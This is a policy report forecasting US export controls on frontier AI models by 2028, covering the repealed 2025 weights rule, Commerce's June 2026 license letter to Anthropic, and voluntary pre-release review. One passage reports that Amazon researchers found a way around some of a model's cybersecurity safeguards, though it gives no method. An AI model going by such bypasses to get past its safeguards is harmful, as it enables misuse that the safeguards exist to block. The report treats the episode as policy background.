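# Prospects for US export controls on frontier AI models by 2028

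## What an export control on an AI model is, and what would count as one by 2028

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending an item abroad or giving it to a foreign person. The United States has used export controls for decades on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses, such as machine tools and advanced computer chips. Since 2025 it has twice extended them to artificial intelligence models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule that required a license to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced models. The department never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026. In June 2026 it tried a faster method, a private letter that cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, but withdrew the letter after 18 days.

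As of December 2026, no published US rule or statute requires a license for a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time). The question is how likely such a requirement is to be in force by the end of 2027, or by the end of 2028. The record so far is mixed. A Democratic administration wrote the weights rule, and a Republican one dropped it as too burdensome. Thirteen months later, the Republican administration turned to a harsher restriction of its own, then abandoned that too.

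### How US export control works

Most of the legal power to control exports of AI models comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses that power to write and enforce the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). ECRA has two aims that are in tension, and the preamble to BIS's January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, cites both. The first is to focus controls on core technologies that could pose a serious threat to national security. The second is to keep the US lead in science and industry, which national security also requires. A control on AI models serves the first aim but does some harm to the second, and much of the dispute is about how large that harm is.

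The EAR works mainly through the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), in which the first digit gives the category and the letter gives the type of item. In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. In 4E091, which BIS created in January 2025 for model weights and has since deleted, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Civilian items with no entry fall into a residual class, EAR99, and usually need a license only for sanctioned destinations, blacklisted buyers or forbidden uses.

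An export control on AI models would have the same parts as the control on gun suppressors in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *News and Updates* for July 2026. BIS took over suppressors from the State Department, which keeps a separate munitions list, and added them to its own list. From 20 November 2026, a seller needs a license for certain exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers (changes of hands or purpose within one foreign country). The license requirement also covers related software and technology, including their release to foreign persons. BIS also made the existing license exceptions for firearms available for suppressors, which lets some shipments go without an application.

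Release to a foreign person can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada, called a deemed export. AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a control on models could determine who may work on them as well as who may buy them. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered the company's own foreign staff in the United States.

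How strictly a control restricts exports depends on the review policy, the standard by which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges license applications. Under a presumption of denial, an applicant should expect a refusal. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application on its facts. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia still needed a license for every sale, but it had a real chance of getting one, provided the buyer screened its customers and an independent US tester had examined the chips.

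The regulations also apply well outside the United States. Under BIS's foreign direct product rules, goods made abroad with US technology can remain subject to the EAR wherever they go. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay BIS about $36 million over foreign-made sensors and software it had sold to the Chinese company Huawei. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials had agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the shipments and the most the statute allows. Because penalties can be this large, a license requirement that BIS intends to enforce changes what companies do as soon as it takes effect.

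### Weights, know-how, hosted access and chips

"Controlling AI" can mean controlling any of several different things. In its January 2025 preamble, BIS described how a model is built. A model starts as an architecture, a design for a long series of mathematical operations that engineers write into code. Its outputs are meaningless at first. Training feeds large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its numerical parameters, the weights, until the outputs become useful. BIS singled out the weights because architectures and supporting code are often public, or at least easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

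The US could control source code and know-how separately from finished models. The EAR's category of "technology" covers information needed to develop, produce or use another item. A blueprint fits that description, and a training recipe might too. A license requirement on such information alone would not restrict the export of finished models, so this forecast does not count it.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers. The user sends a request over the internet, often through a programming interface (API), and receives the model's output. Commerce traditionally did not treat this as an export. A note by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq (2026) cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no code or technology is transferred. The letter to Anthropic treated hosted access as an export, and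 whether the statute supports that is a separate legal question.

The main security difference between weights and hosted access is that only hosted access can be revoked. A provider can shut off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it cannot recall an exported copy of the weights. Anthropic cut off every user in the world because it could not separate foreign persons from Americans at short notice. Hosted access still allows distillation, in which a rival uses a model's outputs to train a smaller model to similar performance. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave this as the reason for including some limits on API access in his proposal for "software export controls", the first item in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023).

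BIS has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that AI models run on since October 2022. In January 2025 it moved to control chips and model weights together, for the same purpose. Large training clusters would be allowed only in places with a low risk of diversion, and American weights could be stored abroad only under strict security. The chip controls have outlasted the controls on weights.

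The phrase "remote access" is confusing here because it can refer to a model or to a chip. The rule that BIS put into effect on 19 November 2026 concerns chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that remote access usually means a customer rents computing power in someone else's data center and receives no hardware, software or technology. Such a customer can train or run its own model, while a customer with hosted access to a model gets answers from someone else's model. The rule requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center that rents out more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that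 list has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

This separation is imperfect. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS, in its commentary on the rule, extends the requirement to data centers whose customer is not Chinese but trains models for a D:5 company or provides models to one. A chip supplier may therefore have to ask who ultimately uses the models. The license is still for the hardware, so an American developer that serves a model from its own data center in Virginia needs no license under this rule, whoever its users are.

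### From voluntary review to statute

The government can restrict the spread of a model through measures that vary widely in strength. Voluntary review is the weakest. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a way for developers to work with the government on the release of frontier models, but companies can legally decline to take part.

BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it privately that it needs a license for specified exports. The letter is not a rule, but it binds the company that receives it as firmly as a rule would. It binds nobody else, and the public may never see it. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes them as frequent forerunners of broader public restrictions. A letter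 is therefore some evidence that a rule may follow.

An interim final rule is a public regulation that takes effect at or near publication and is open to public comment afterwards. The November 2026 chip rule took effect the day it was published, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the comment deadline. A final rule ranks a little higher because the agency has finished deciding, but both bind companies equally. Neither is especially durable. In September 2025, for example, BIS rescinded a Biden-era interim final rule on firearms exports and restored the earlier rules.

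A statute ranks highest, since only Congress can repeal it. But some statutes only authorize an agency to act. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has not become law, would authorize BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items. Even if Congress passed it, no developer would need a license until BIS wrote a rule under it.

### The test for a formal control

In this forecast, a formal control is a license requirement on AI model weights or on access to AI models that is in force under a statute or a published regulation, whether an interim final rule or a final rule. Letters and voluntary reviews do not count.

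The requirement has to be specifically about models. US sanctions already bar companies from selling most things to North Korea, including AI services, but a rule that covers models only because it covers nearly everything does not count. An entry on the Commerce Control List would count, even under 0Y521, the temporary code BIS uses for items without a permanent place. So would a requirement with generous exceptions for allies, or one under which BIS approved most applications. An is-informed requirement would also count if BIS imposed it by amending the EAR, which some of its powers allow, because the text would then be public. A proposed rule would not count, nor would an executive order telling Commerce to write a rule.

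"In force" needs more care, because a rule can be on the books without anyone having to obey it. The January 2025 rule, for example, took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to GAO, the auditor that works for Congress. Two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that the head of BIS told enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the formal repeal reported in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes companies in that period as making risk-based decisions about compliance.

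BIS can also suspend a rule formally. In September 2025 it extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by firms already on them, and in November 2025 it issued a second rule suspending that change for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) notes a further extension of the suspension. Companies knew the rule's status, but it imposed no obligations on them while it was suspended.

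A control is therefore in force once its compliance date has passed, unless a stay or an announced policy of non-enforcement suspends it. BIS does not need to have fined anyone, since enforcement cases take years and companies change their behavior long before the first penalty. This test is stricter than a lawyer's usual sense of an "effective" rule because developers, foreign customers and foreign governments want to know whether a model will need a license, and counting a rule that nobody applies would mislead them.

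"By 2028" can mean before 2028 begins or before it ends, so the forecast has two deadlines, 31 December 2027 and 31 December 2028. The second falls after the November 2028 presidential election but before the next inauguration. A control counts if it is in force on any day between December 2026 and the deadline, even if the government later repeals it, so the probability for the later deadline cannot be lower than the probability for the earlier one.

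The test has no geographic requirement, so a control on China alone would count. How much a "yes" would mean therefore depends partly on how broad the control is. The January 2025 rule required a license for any destination, and the June 2026 letter covered every foreign person. The main provision of the November chip rule applies based on the customer's nationality and does not affect most other customers. A model control limited in that way would be by far the easiest to adopt, but it would also change the least, because the leading American developers already decline to serve China as a matter of company policy. Forecasters have considered broad controls much less likely than narrow ones. In January 2025, the Metaculus question group *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026* showed an 85% chance of denying transfers to as many as 99 countries and a 10% chance of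 denying them to 100 or more.

### Four hard cases and how other questions would treat them

Four recent measures fail the test, each for a different reason. BIS published the January 2025 weights rule, but no company ever had to comply with it. Anthropic had to obey the June 2026 letter at once, but Commerce never issued it as a public regulation. The 2026 review is voluntary, so a developer may refuse to take part. The November 2026 chip rule is public and binding, but its license covers chips and servers rather than models, even where the aim is to keep a Chinese company from training a model.

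By this standard the United States has never had a formal control on AI models, but if a rule on the books is enough, it had one for 22 months. Both descriptions are fair, and public forecasts differ in which standard they use.

The best-known version of the question is Manifold's *Will the US implement software export controls for frontier AI models*, a play-money market that grew out of Muehlhauser's proposal. It resolves yes if the United States "creates a policy by 2028" to control the export of frontier models. Traders have put the chance at 77%. Under this wording, the policy need not be binding, remain in force, or apply to more than one company, and one commenter has argued that the market should already have resolved yes because of the January 2025 rule. Another market, Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026), opened after the letter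 to Anthropic and resolves yes if another American model faces a binding restriction before 2027. A directive counts as soon as the government issues it, even if officials later withdraw it or a court strikes it down, but controls on chips do not count. Traders have put the chance at 52%.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the think tank RAND, posed two relevant questions. *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) required a legally enforceable measure that was not limited to one country or one entity, though a rule could count even if the government had delayed enforcing it. The letter to Anthropic fell within the question's window of November 2025 to July 2026, but it would not count because it names a single company. An earlier and broader question, *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), covered chips,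 cloud computing and weights together. It resolved no for 2025, with a final crowd forecast of 5%. A contract listed on Coinbase is the strictest about the type of measure, since it pays out only if a bill regulating AI becomes law by 1 January 2027. Qualifying provisions include limits on selling American language-model products to foreign customers.

The table applies each question's wording to the four measures, but leaves out the questions' date windows and the second Manifold market's exclusion of the two Anthropic models.

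| Wording | January 2025 weights rule | June 2026 letter | 2026 voluntary review | November 2026 chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal control, in force | No | No | No | No |
| Formal control, on the books | Yes | No | No | No |
| Manifold, "creates a policy" | Probably yes | Arguable | No | No |
| Manifold, binding directive | Arguable | Yes | No | No |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, frontier AI | Yes | No | No | Arguable |
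| RAND Forecasting Initiative, chips, cloud or weights | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Coinbase, statute only | No | No | No | No |

Real forecasting questions have run into the same problem. Manifold's *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls* (2025) resolved no in August 2025, although the full text of those controls was still in the regulations. Metaculus' *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* covered the period before 2026 and stood at 75% early in 2025. In September, eight months after BIS had published a control on model weights, the question was still open, at 65%. The rule was public, so much of the remaining doubt must have been about whether it counted. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), which covered access to generative AI before 2026, had fallen to 1.9% late in 2025. The letter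 to Anthropic came within about six months of that question's deadline.

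## The model-weight rule of January 2025 and its repeal

The January 2025 rule contained the first export controls on AI model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). Officials drafting a successor would probably start from this text, so its details affect how soon a new control could appear and what it would cover.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

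The one-line entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". In technical notes, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined parameters as the model's weights, and operations as the mathematical steps of pre-training (the first and largest stage) and of any later training, such as fine-tuning. Collecting and selecting the data did not count.

BIS showed how to count training operations for a simple network layer with N parameters. Each training example takes 2N operations on the forward pass and 4N on the backward pass, when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the weights, so a dataset of D examples takes 6ND operations. By the same formula, training a model with one trillion parameters, all active on every example, would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models train on).

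Developers could not easily avoid the threshold by training one model on another's output. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it. Suppose a company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and spends a fifth of them on unpublished text from an older model, whose weights are also unpublished and which took 5×10^25 operations to train. The count for the new model is at least 1.4×10^26, well over the threshold.

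### Who could receive the weights

The license requirement was worldwide, and BIS would presumptively deny a license if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, was headquartered outside 19 listed places: the United States, ten members of the European Union, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) points out that the list left out friendly countries such as Iceland and Israel, and much of Eastern Europe.

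A new license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), let developers send weights without a license to companies from the listed places, whether those companies stored the weights at home or in a third country other than Macau or a country in Group D:5. Eligibility depended on where the parent company was based. An American developer could keep its weights in its own data center in Brazil, but it could not use the exception to send them to the London office of a Swiss bank, because Switzerland was not listed.

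The exception's security conditions were to apply from 15 January 2026. An accredited outside assessor had to attest each year that the data center met demanding federal security standards. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The weights had to be kept on machines that no other organization used. No one who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country could have unescorted access.

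BIS also wanted to stop anyone from copying the weights out slowly. Operators had to cap the rate at which data could leave through any connection to the weights. If the cap was high enough for someone to extract the whole model within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second.

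The rule treated foreign staff leniently. Its license requirement did not apply to deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the listed places, including the United States. A Chinese or Indian citizen with a permanent job at an American laboratory could therefore keep working with the weights, although a visiting researcher might have needed a license. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was much harsher on this point.

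BIS extended the control to foreign developers through a new foreign direct product rule. Weights produced outside the United States fell under the EAR if the developer had trained them on advanced chips or servers that were subject to the EAR. BIS treated those chips as major components of the "plant" that had produced the weights, as it might treat machinery in a factory. A French company that trained a closed model on Nvidia chips in Paris with 2×10^26 operations would have needed an American license to send the weights to an Indian customer, but could have used the AIA exception to send them to a German one. The rule would still have covered the model if the company had later fine-tuned it on other hardware or compressed it.

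BIS said it was imposing no new restrictions on access to models through applications or programming interfaces, because it wanted foreign customers to be able to use the best American models without holding the weights. It was more wary of cloud companies that train models for others. BIS told these providers to treat it as a red flag if a company based outside the listed places had its US subsidiary rent American computing power to train a model above the threshold. The subsidiary might send the finished weights to its parent, and the provider could then be liable for aiding a violation.

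### The three exclusions

Three exclusions kept the control away from open-weight models and from closed models that were no better than what anyone could download.

The rule did not control published weights. BIS relied on a general provision of the EAR that exempts published technology. It also judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, because small companies and independent safety researchers depend on such models. A developer that needed a license to send its weights to a Swiss bank could therefore post them online without one.

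A closed model was also exempt if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. BIS defined this threshold, called the "open-model figure" here, as the number of operations that the most efficient published training methods would need to produce a model with the same scores on widely used benchmarks. It can therefore differ from the number that the open model's developer actually used.

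Suppose a developer releases the best open-weight model yet, trained with 3×10^26 operations. If the developer used the most efficient published methods, the open-model figure becomes 3×10^26, and closed models below that figure are no longer controlled. If published methods could have matched the result with 2×10^26 operations, only closed models below 2×10^26 are released from the control. The table shows the effect on four closed models, assuming no earlier open model had raised the figure above 10^26.

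| Operations used to train the closed model | Before the open model | After, if the open-model figure is 3×10^26 | After, if the open-model figure is 2×10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9×10^26 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| 1.5×10^26 | Controlled | Exempt | Exempt |
| 2.5×10^26 | Controlled | Exempt | Controlled |
| 4×10^26 | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |

BIS described this exclusion in the preamble as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the regulation compares the number of operations used in training. BIS observed that closed developers get more capability out of the same computing power because of their proprietary techniques. A closed model trained on 2.5×10^26 operations could therefore be clearly better than an open one trained on 3×10^26 and still become exempt. BIS also specified that the open-model figure should not fall as algorithms improve,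 so a model that had become exempt would not come back under control for that reason.

The last exclusion covered open-weight models that a company had trained further in private. The resulting model stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5×10^25 operations or 25% of the open-model figure, whichever was higher. The open-model figure could differ from the training count of the model the company started from.

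A company that adds 1.5×10^25 operations to an open model trained on 2×10^26 needs no license, whatever the open-model figure is, because the addition is below 2.5×10^25. This is true even though the combined total of 2.15×10^26 is more than twice the threshold. If the open-model figure is 2×10^26, the limit on additional training rises to 5×10^25. An addition of 6×10^25 would exceed that limit, and the total of 2.6×10^26 would also be too high for the exclusion for closed models that trail the best open one.

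Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) gives the limit on extra training as 10^25 operations or 10%, which does not match the published regulation. The entry uses 10% only for training on another model's output. BIS's preamble gives the fixed limit as 2×10^25 operations, but the regulatory text, which binds exporters, gives 2.5×10^25. That figure also makes more sense, because it is exactly a quarter of the 10^26 threshold. The company in the example needs no license under either of BIS's figures.

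### Why BIS chose this control

BIS relied on assessments by the US intelligence community and the Department of Homeland Security that advanced models could help people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction. It also cited the models' potential use in offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. It reviewed license applications with a presumption of denial because a terrorist group that obtained the weights even once might keep the model's full abilities permanently.

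BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations based on what it thought it could still control. Developers had already stored the weights of models below that level around the world, and foreign companies offered similar models, so requiring licenses for them would have achieved little. Government experts expected models at 10^26 to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS also wanted the newest weights to spread in stages, so that officials and developers could study each generation and work on safeguards before it was everywhere.

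In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that no open-weight model was known to have passed 10^26 operations. The Mondaq summary reports a broader claim, that BIS believed no existing model met the criteria for control. BIS also called models at the 10^26 level "the next generation", which suggests that it expected the control to matter mainly for future models. If so, the immediate burden on developers would have been small but would have grown with each new model.

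### From non-enforcement to repeal

On 13 May 2025, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS promised a replacement, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). The department said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new regulation, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. In the same article, chipmakers and the European Commission complained about limits on chips and the ranking of countries. The control on weights seems to have been dropped largely because it was part of the same rule.

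The repeal had at least one effect beyond the export of models. As Mondaq explains, the red flag for cloud providers had in effect limited renting out computing power to train models for Chinese companies. Without ECCN 4E091, the models trained this way were no longer controlled, and no other export rule clearly covered the service. BIS returned to this problem in November 2026 with a control on chips in data centers.

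For a while it was unclear whether the weights control would be repealed permanently. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS said it intended to rescind only "portions" of the January rule. BIS sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* describes a draft, withdrawn the same day, that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. When news of that draft leaked, Commerce said it would not return to the Biden framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous".

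BIS then planned to complete the repeal by the end of the 2026 fiscal year on 30 September, according to Miller Chevalier (2026). It missed that deadline by seven weeks. The repeal rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed ECCN 4E091, the foreign direct product rule for weights, the AIA exception, and the data center program whose guidelines contained the security conditions.

BIS has said little in public about why it dropped the weights control. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers only chips and servers ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). It does not mention model weights or the repeal, and contains no promise of a replacement. The Vanguard USA quotes a statement in the new rule that the Biden framework "has never been enforced", and Holland & Knight presents the repeal as consistent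 with the earlier promise not to enforce it. Neither point is an objection to controlling weights in principle.

Still, BIS chose to remove ECCN 4E091. It kept other parts of the January 2025 rule. National Law Review lists the rule's license exception for chip manufacturing among the provisions that remain. BIS could have kept 4E091 too, perhaps with a higher threshold or fewer countries. It removed the entry five months after Commerce had used a letter to restrict two Anthropic models, so officials had recent reason to consider whether they wanted a standing control. This is modest evidence that they did not want this one, and weaker evidence about whether they would want a control with a different design.

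### What a new rule could reuse

Much of the technical drafting would still be usable in a new rule. The definitions of parameters and operations still work, as does the method for counting training on another model's output. The foreign direct product rule for weights depended on existing control list entries for chips and servers, so BIS could restore it with few changes. The security conditions would have to go elsewhere in the regulations, but most of them refer to standards that other federal agencies maintain. The exemption for permanent employees would also be worth keeping, since American laboratories could otherwise need licenses for many of their own researchers.

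The 10^26-operation threshold is out of date. In January 2025 BIS expected leading developers to keep increasing the scale of training several-fold each year. At threefold annual growth, a developer that used 10^26 operations at the start of 2025 would use 9×10^26 at the start of 2027 and 2.7×10^27 a year later. The threshold would then cover models well behind the frontier, unless open-weight models had advanced fast enough to exempt them. A drafter could raise the threshold or replace this proxy for capability with a direct test of what a model can do.

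The exclusion for closed models that trail the best open one was sensible but would have been hard to apply. BIS did not state the open-model figure in the rule, so exporters were to rely on its guidance, on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), or on a BIS ruling about their own model. The government would have had to update the figure whenever a better open model appeared, and until it did, a developer could not have been sure whether it needed a license.

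The list of favored countries would be the hardest part to bring back. The Trump administration has publicly rejected ranking countries, and the European Commission objected that the list made some EU members second-tier. A control limited to companies from Macau and Group D:5, a grouping BIS already uses in its chip rules, would avoid that dispute. But it would give up the main protection of the 2025 design, which was to stop weights from reaching China through a company in a third country.

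The old text also contains nothing an official could use to control hosted access. A rule with the same reach as the letter to Anthropic would need new definitions of "access" and "user", and it would raise legal questions that a control on weights mostly avoids.

Until the repeal, Commerce could have brought the control into force just by announcing an enforcement date. Now it has to publish a new rule. This need not take long, because ECRA allows BIS to issue one without first seeking public comment, as it did in January 2025. But officials would have to agree on a text again, and the administration's one known attempt at a global replacement, the chip draft of early 2026, did not get past White House review.

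## Control by private letter and voluntary review in 2026

While the weights rule remained in the regulations but was not enforced, the Trump administration found other ways to limit who could use a frontier model. On 2 June 2026 it ordered a voluntary review of new models before release. Ten days later it sent one developer a private letter under the export powers of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Neither measure is a formal control, but both affect whether the government will adopt one. Officials have less reason to publish a rule if they can get what they want through requests and letters, though companies and lawmakers may push them to publish one if they object to this treatment.

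### The letters to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to the general public, with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity.

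Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes the letter as requiring an individual license before any export, reexport or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restriction. He cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. Whether those laws cover hosted models is a separate legal question.

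The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it would comply but called the decision a misunderstanding. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute, but did not think the directive had followed such a process.

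The dispute was about a method Amazon researchers had found for bypassing some of Fable 5's safeguards, which let the model do some cybersecurity work that Anthropic meant to block. Anthropic says it tested several weaker models that were already available, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that all of them could do the same work. If so, foreign users could get whatever the letter denied them from other models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports the administration's version, which is that Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to take them seriously. Commerce has not published its assessment, so outsiders cannot check which account is closer to the truth.

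Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The organizations were American but needed the exemption because many of them employ foreigners. Lutnick left the restriction on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The interim result was odd because Commerce had cleared the more dangerous version for a few users while still restricting the version with stronger safeguards.

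Commerce withdrew the license requirement for both models on 30 June. According to DW's report on the letter, which Reuters saw, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Cybersecurity News (2026) adds that the company agreed to disclose malicious activity involving the two models and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

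Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail. For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. It would notify officials of significant bypasses and show them its threat reports before publication. It also promised computing power for government testing and research, and help with a shared voluntary standard for the industry. It had already trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests.

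These promises resemble the conditions that BIS attaches to a license, except that no license exists. Anthropic would break no law by going back on them, but it knows that Commerce could respond with another letter. The promises also cover future models, whereas the license requirement applied to only two models.

The table separates what the government required from what Anthropic offered.

| Period in 2026 | License needed for foreign persons | Fable 5 users | Mythos 5 users |
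|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | None | General public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Both models | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 to 30 June | Fable 5 for all; Mythos 5 outside the approved list | Nobody | Approved US organizations, as Anthropic restored access |
| From 1 July | None | General public worldwide | Selected organizations |

Access to Mythos 5 remained limited after 30 June, but no longer because of export law. Anthropic had restricted the model before the first letter and continued to do so afterwards, while working with the government on which further partners to admit. It also limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences when it released Fable 5.1 to the public in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Counting these limits as export controls would overstate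 how much of the June policy remains.

### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the episode on 14 July at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on the bureau's budget. S&P Global (2026) reports that the letter did not go through interagency review. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licenses, but Kessler said BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way before it sends an is-informed letter. Commerce could therefore impose a worldwide license requirement without the agreement of the departments that help decide whether to grant the licenses.

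Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, Kessler pointed to Commerce's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

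Anthropic, however, says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The two statements are compatible, since officials can consider safeguards strong and still find the remaining risk too high. But Commerce has not explained why every foreign user had to be cut off despite the test results. A published rule would have needed at least a preamble giving reasons, as the January 2025 rule had.

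Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict how widely a model spreads, and that developers who stay outside the process in the June executive order now know this. His answer is the clearest official link between the letter and the voluntary review, because it gives a developer that declines the review reason to expect a letter.

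Kessler also gave the best evidence that something more formal might follow. Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that, when asked whether the administration would set public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, Kessler answered, "I think that's going to happen." But such rules need not require licenses, and at the same hearing Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

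### The executive order and the staged release of GPT-5.6

Government testing before release was already common when the order appeared. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic had by then worked with government testers for almost two years.

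Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave this practice a structure. It directed agencies to develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses that test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners with officials. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

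The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Officials have since cited this clause as proof that no approval is needed, but it does not forbid an agency to create such a requirement under another power, and a later clause preserves the authority that agencies already have by law. BIS has that authority under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), so the order would not stop it from publishing a license requirement for models. The order did not stop the letter to Anthropic either, although the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls that letter a "stark contradiction" of the order.

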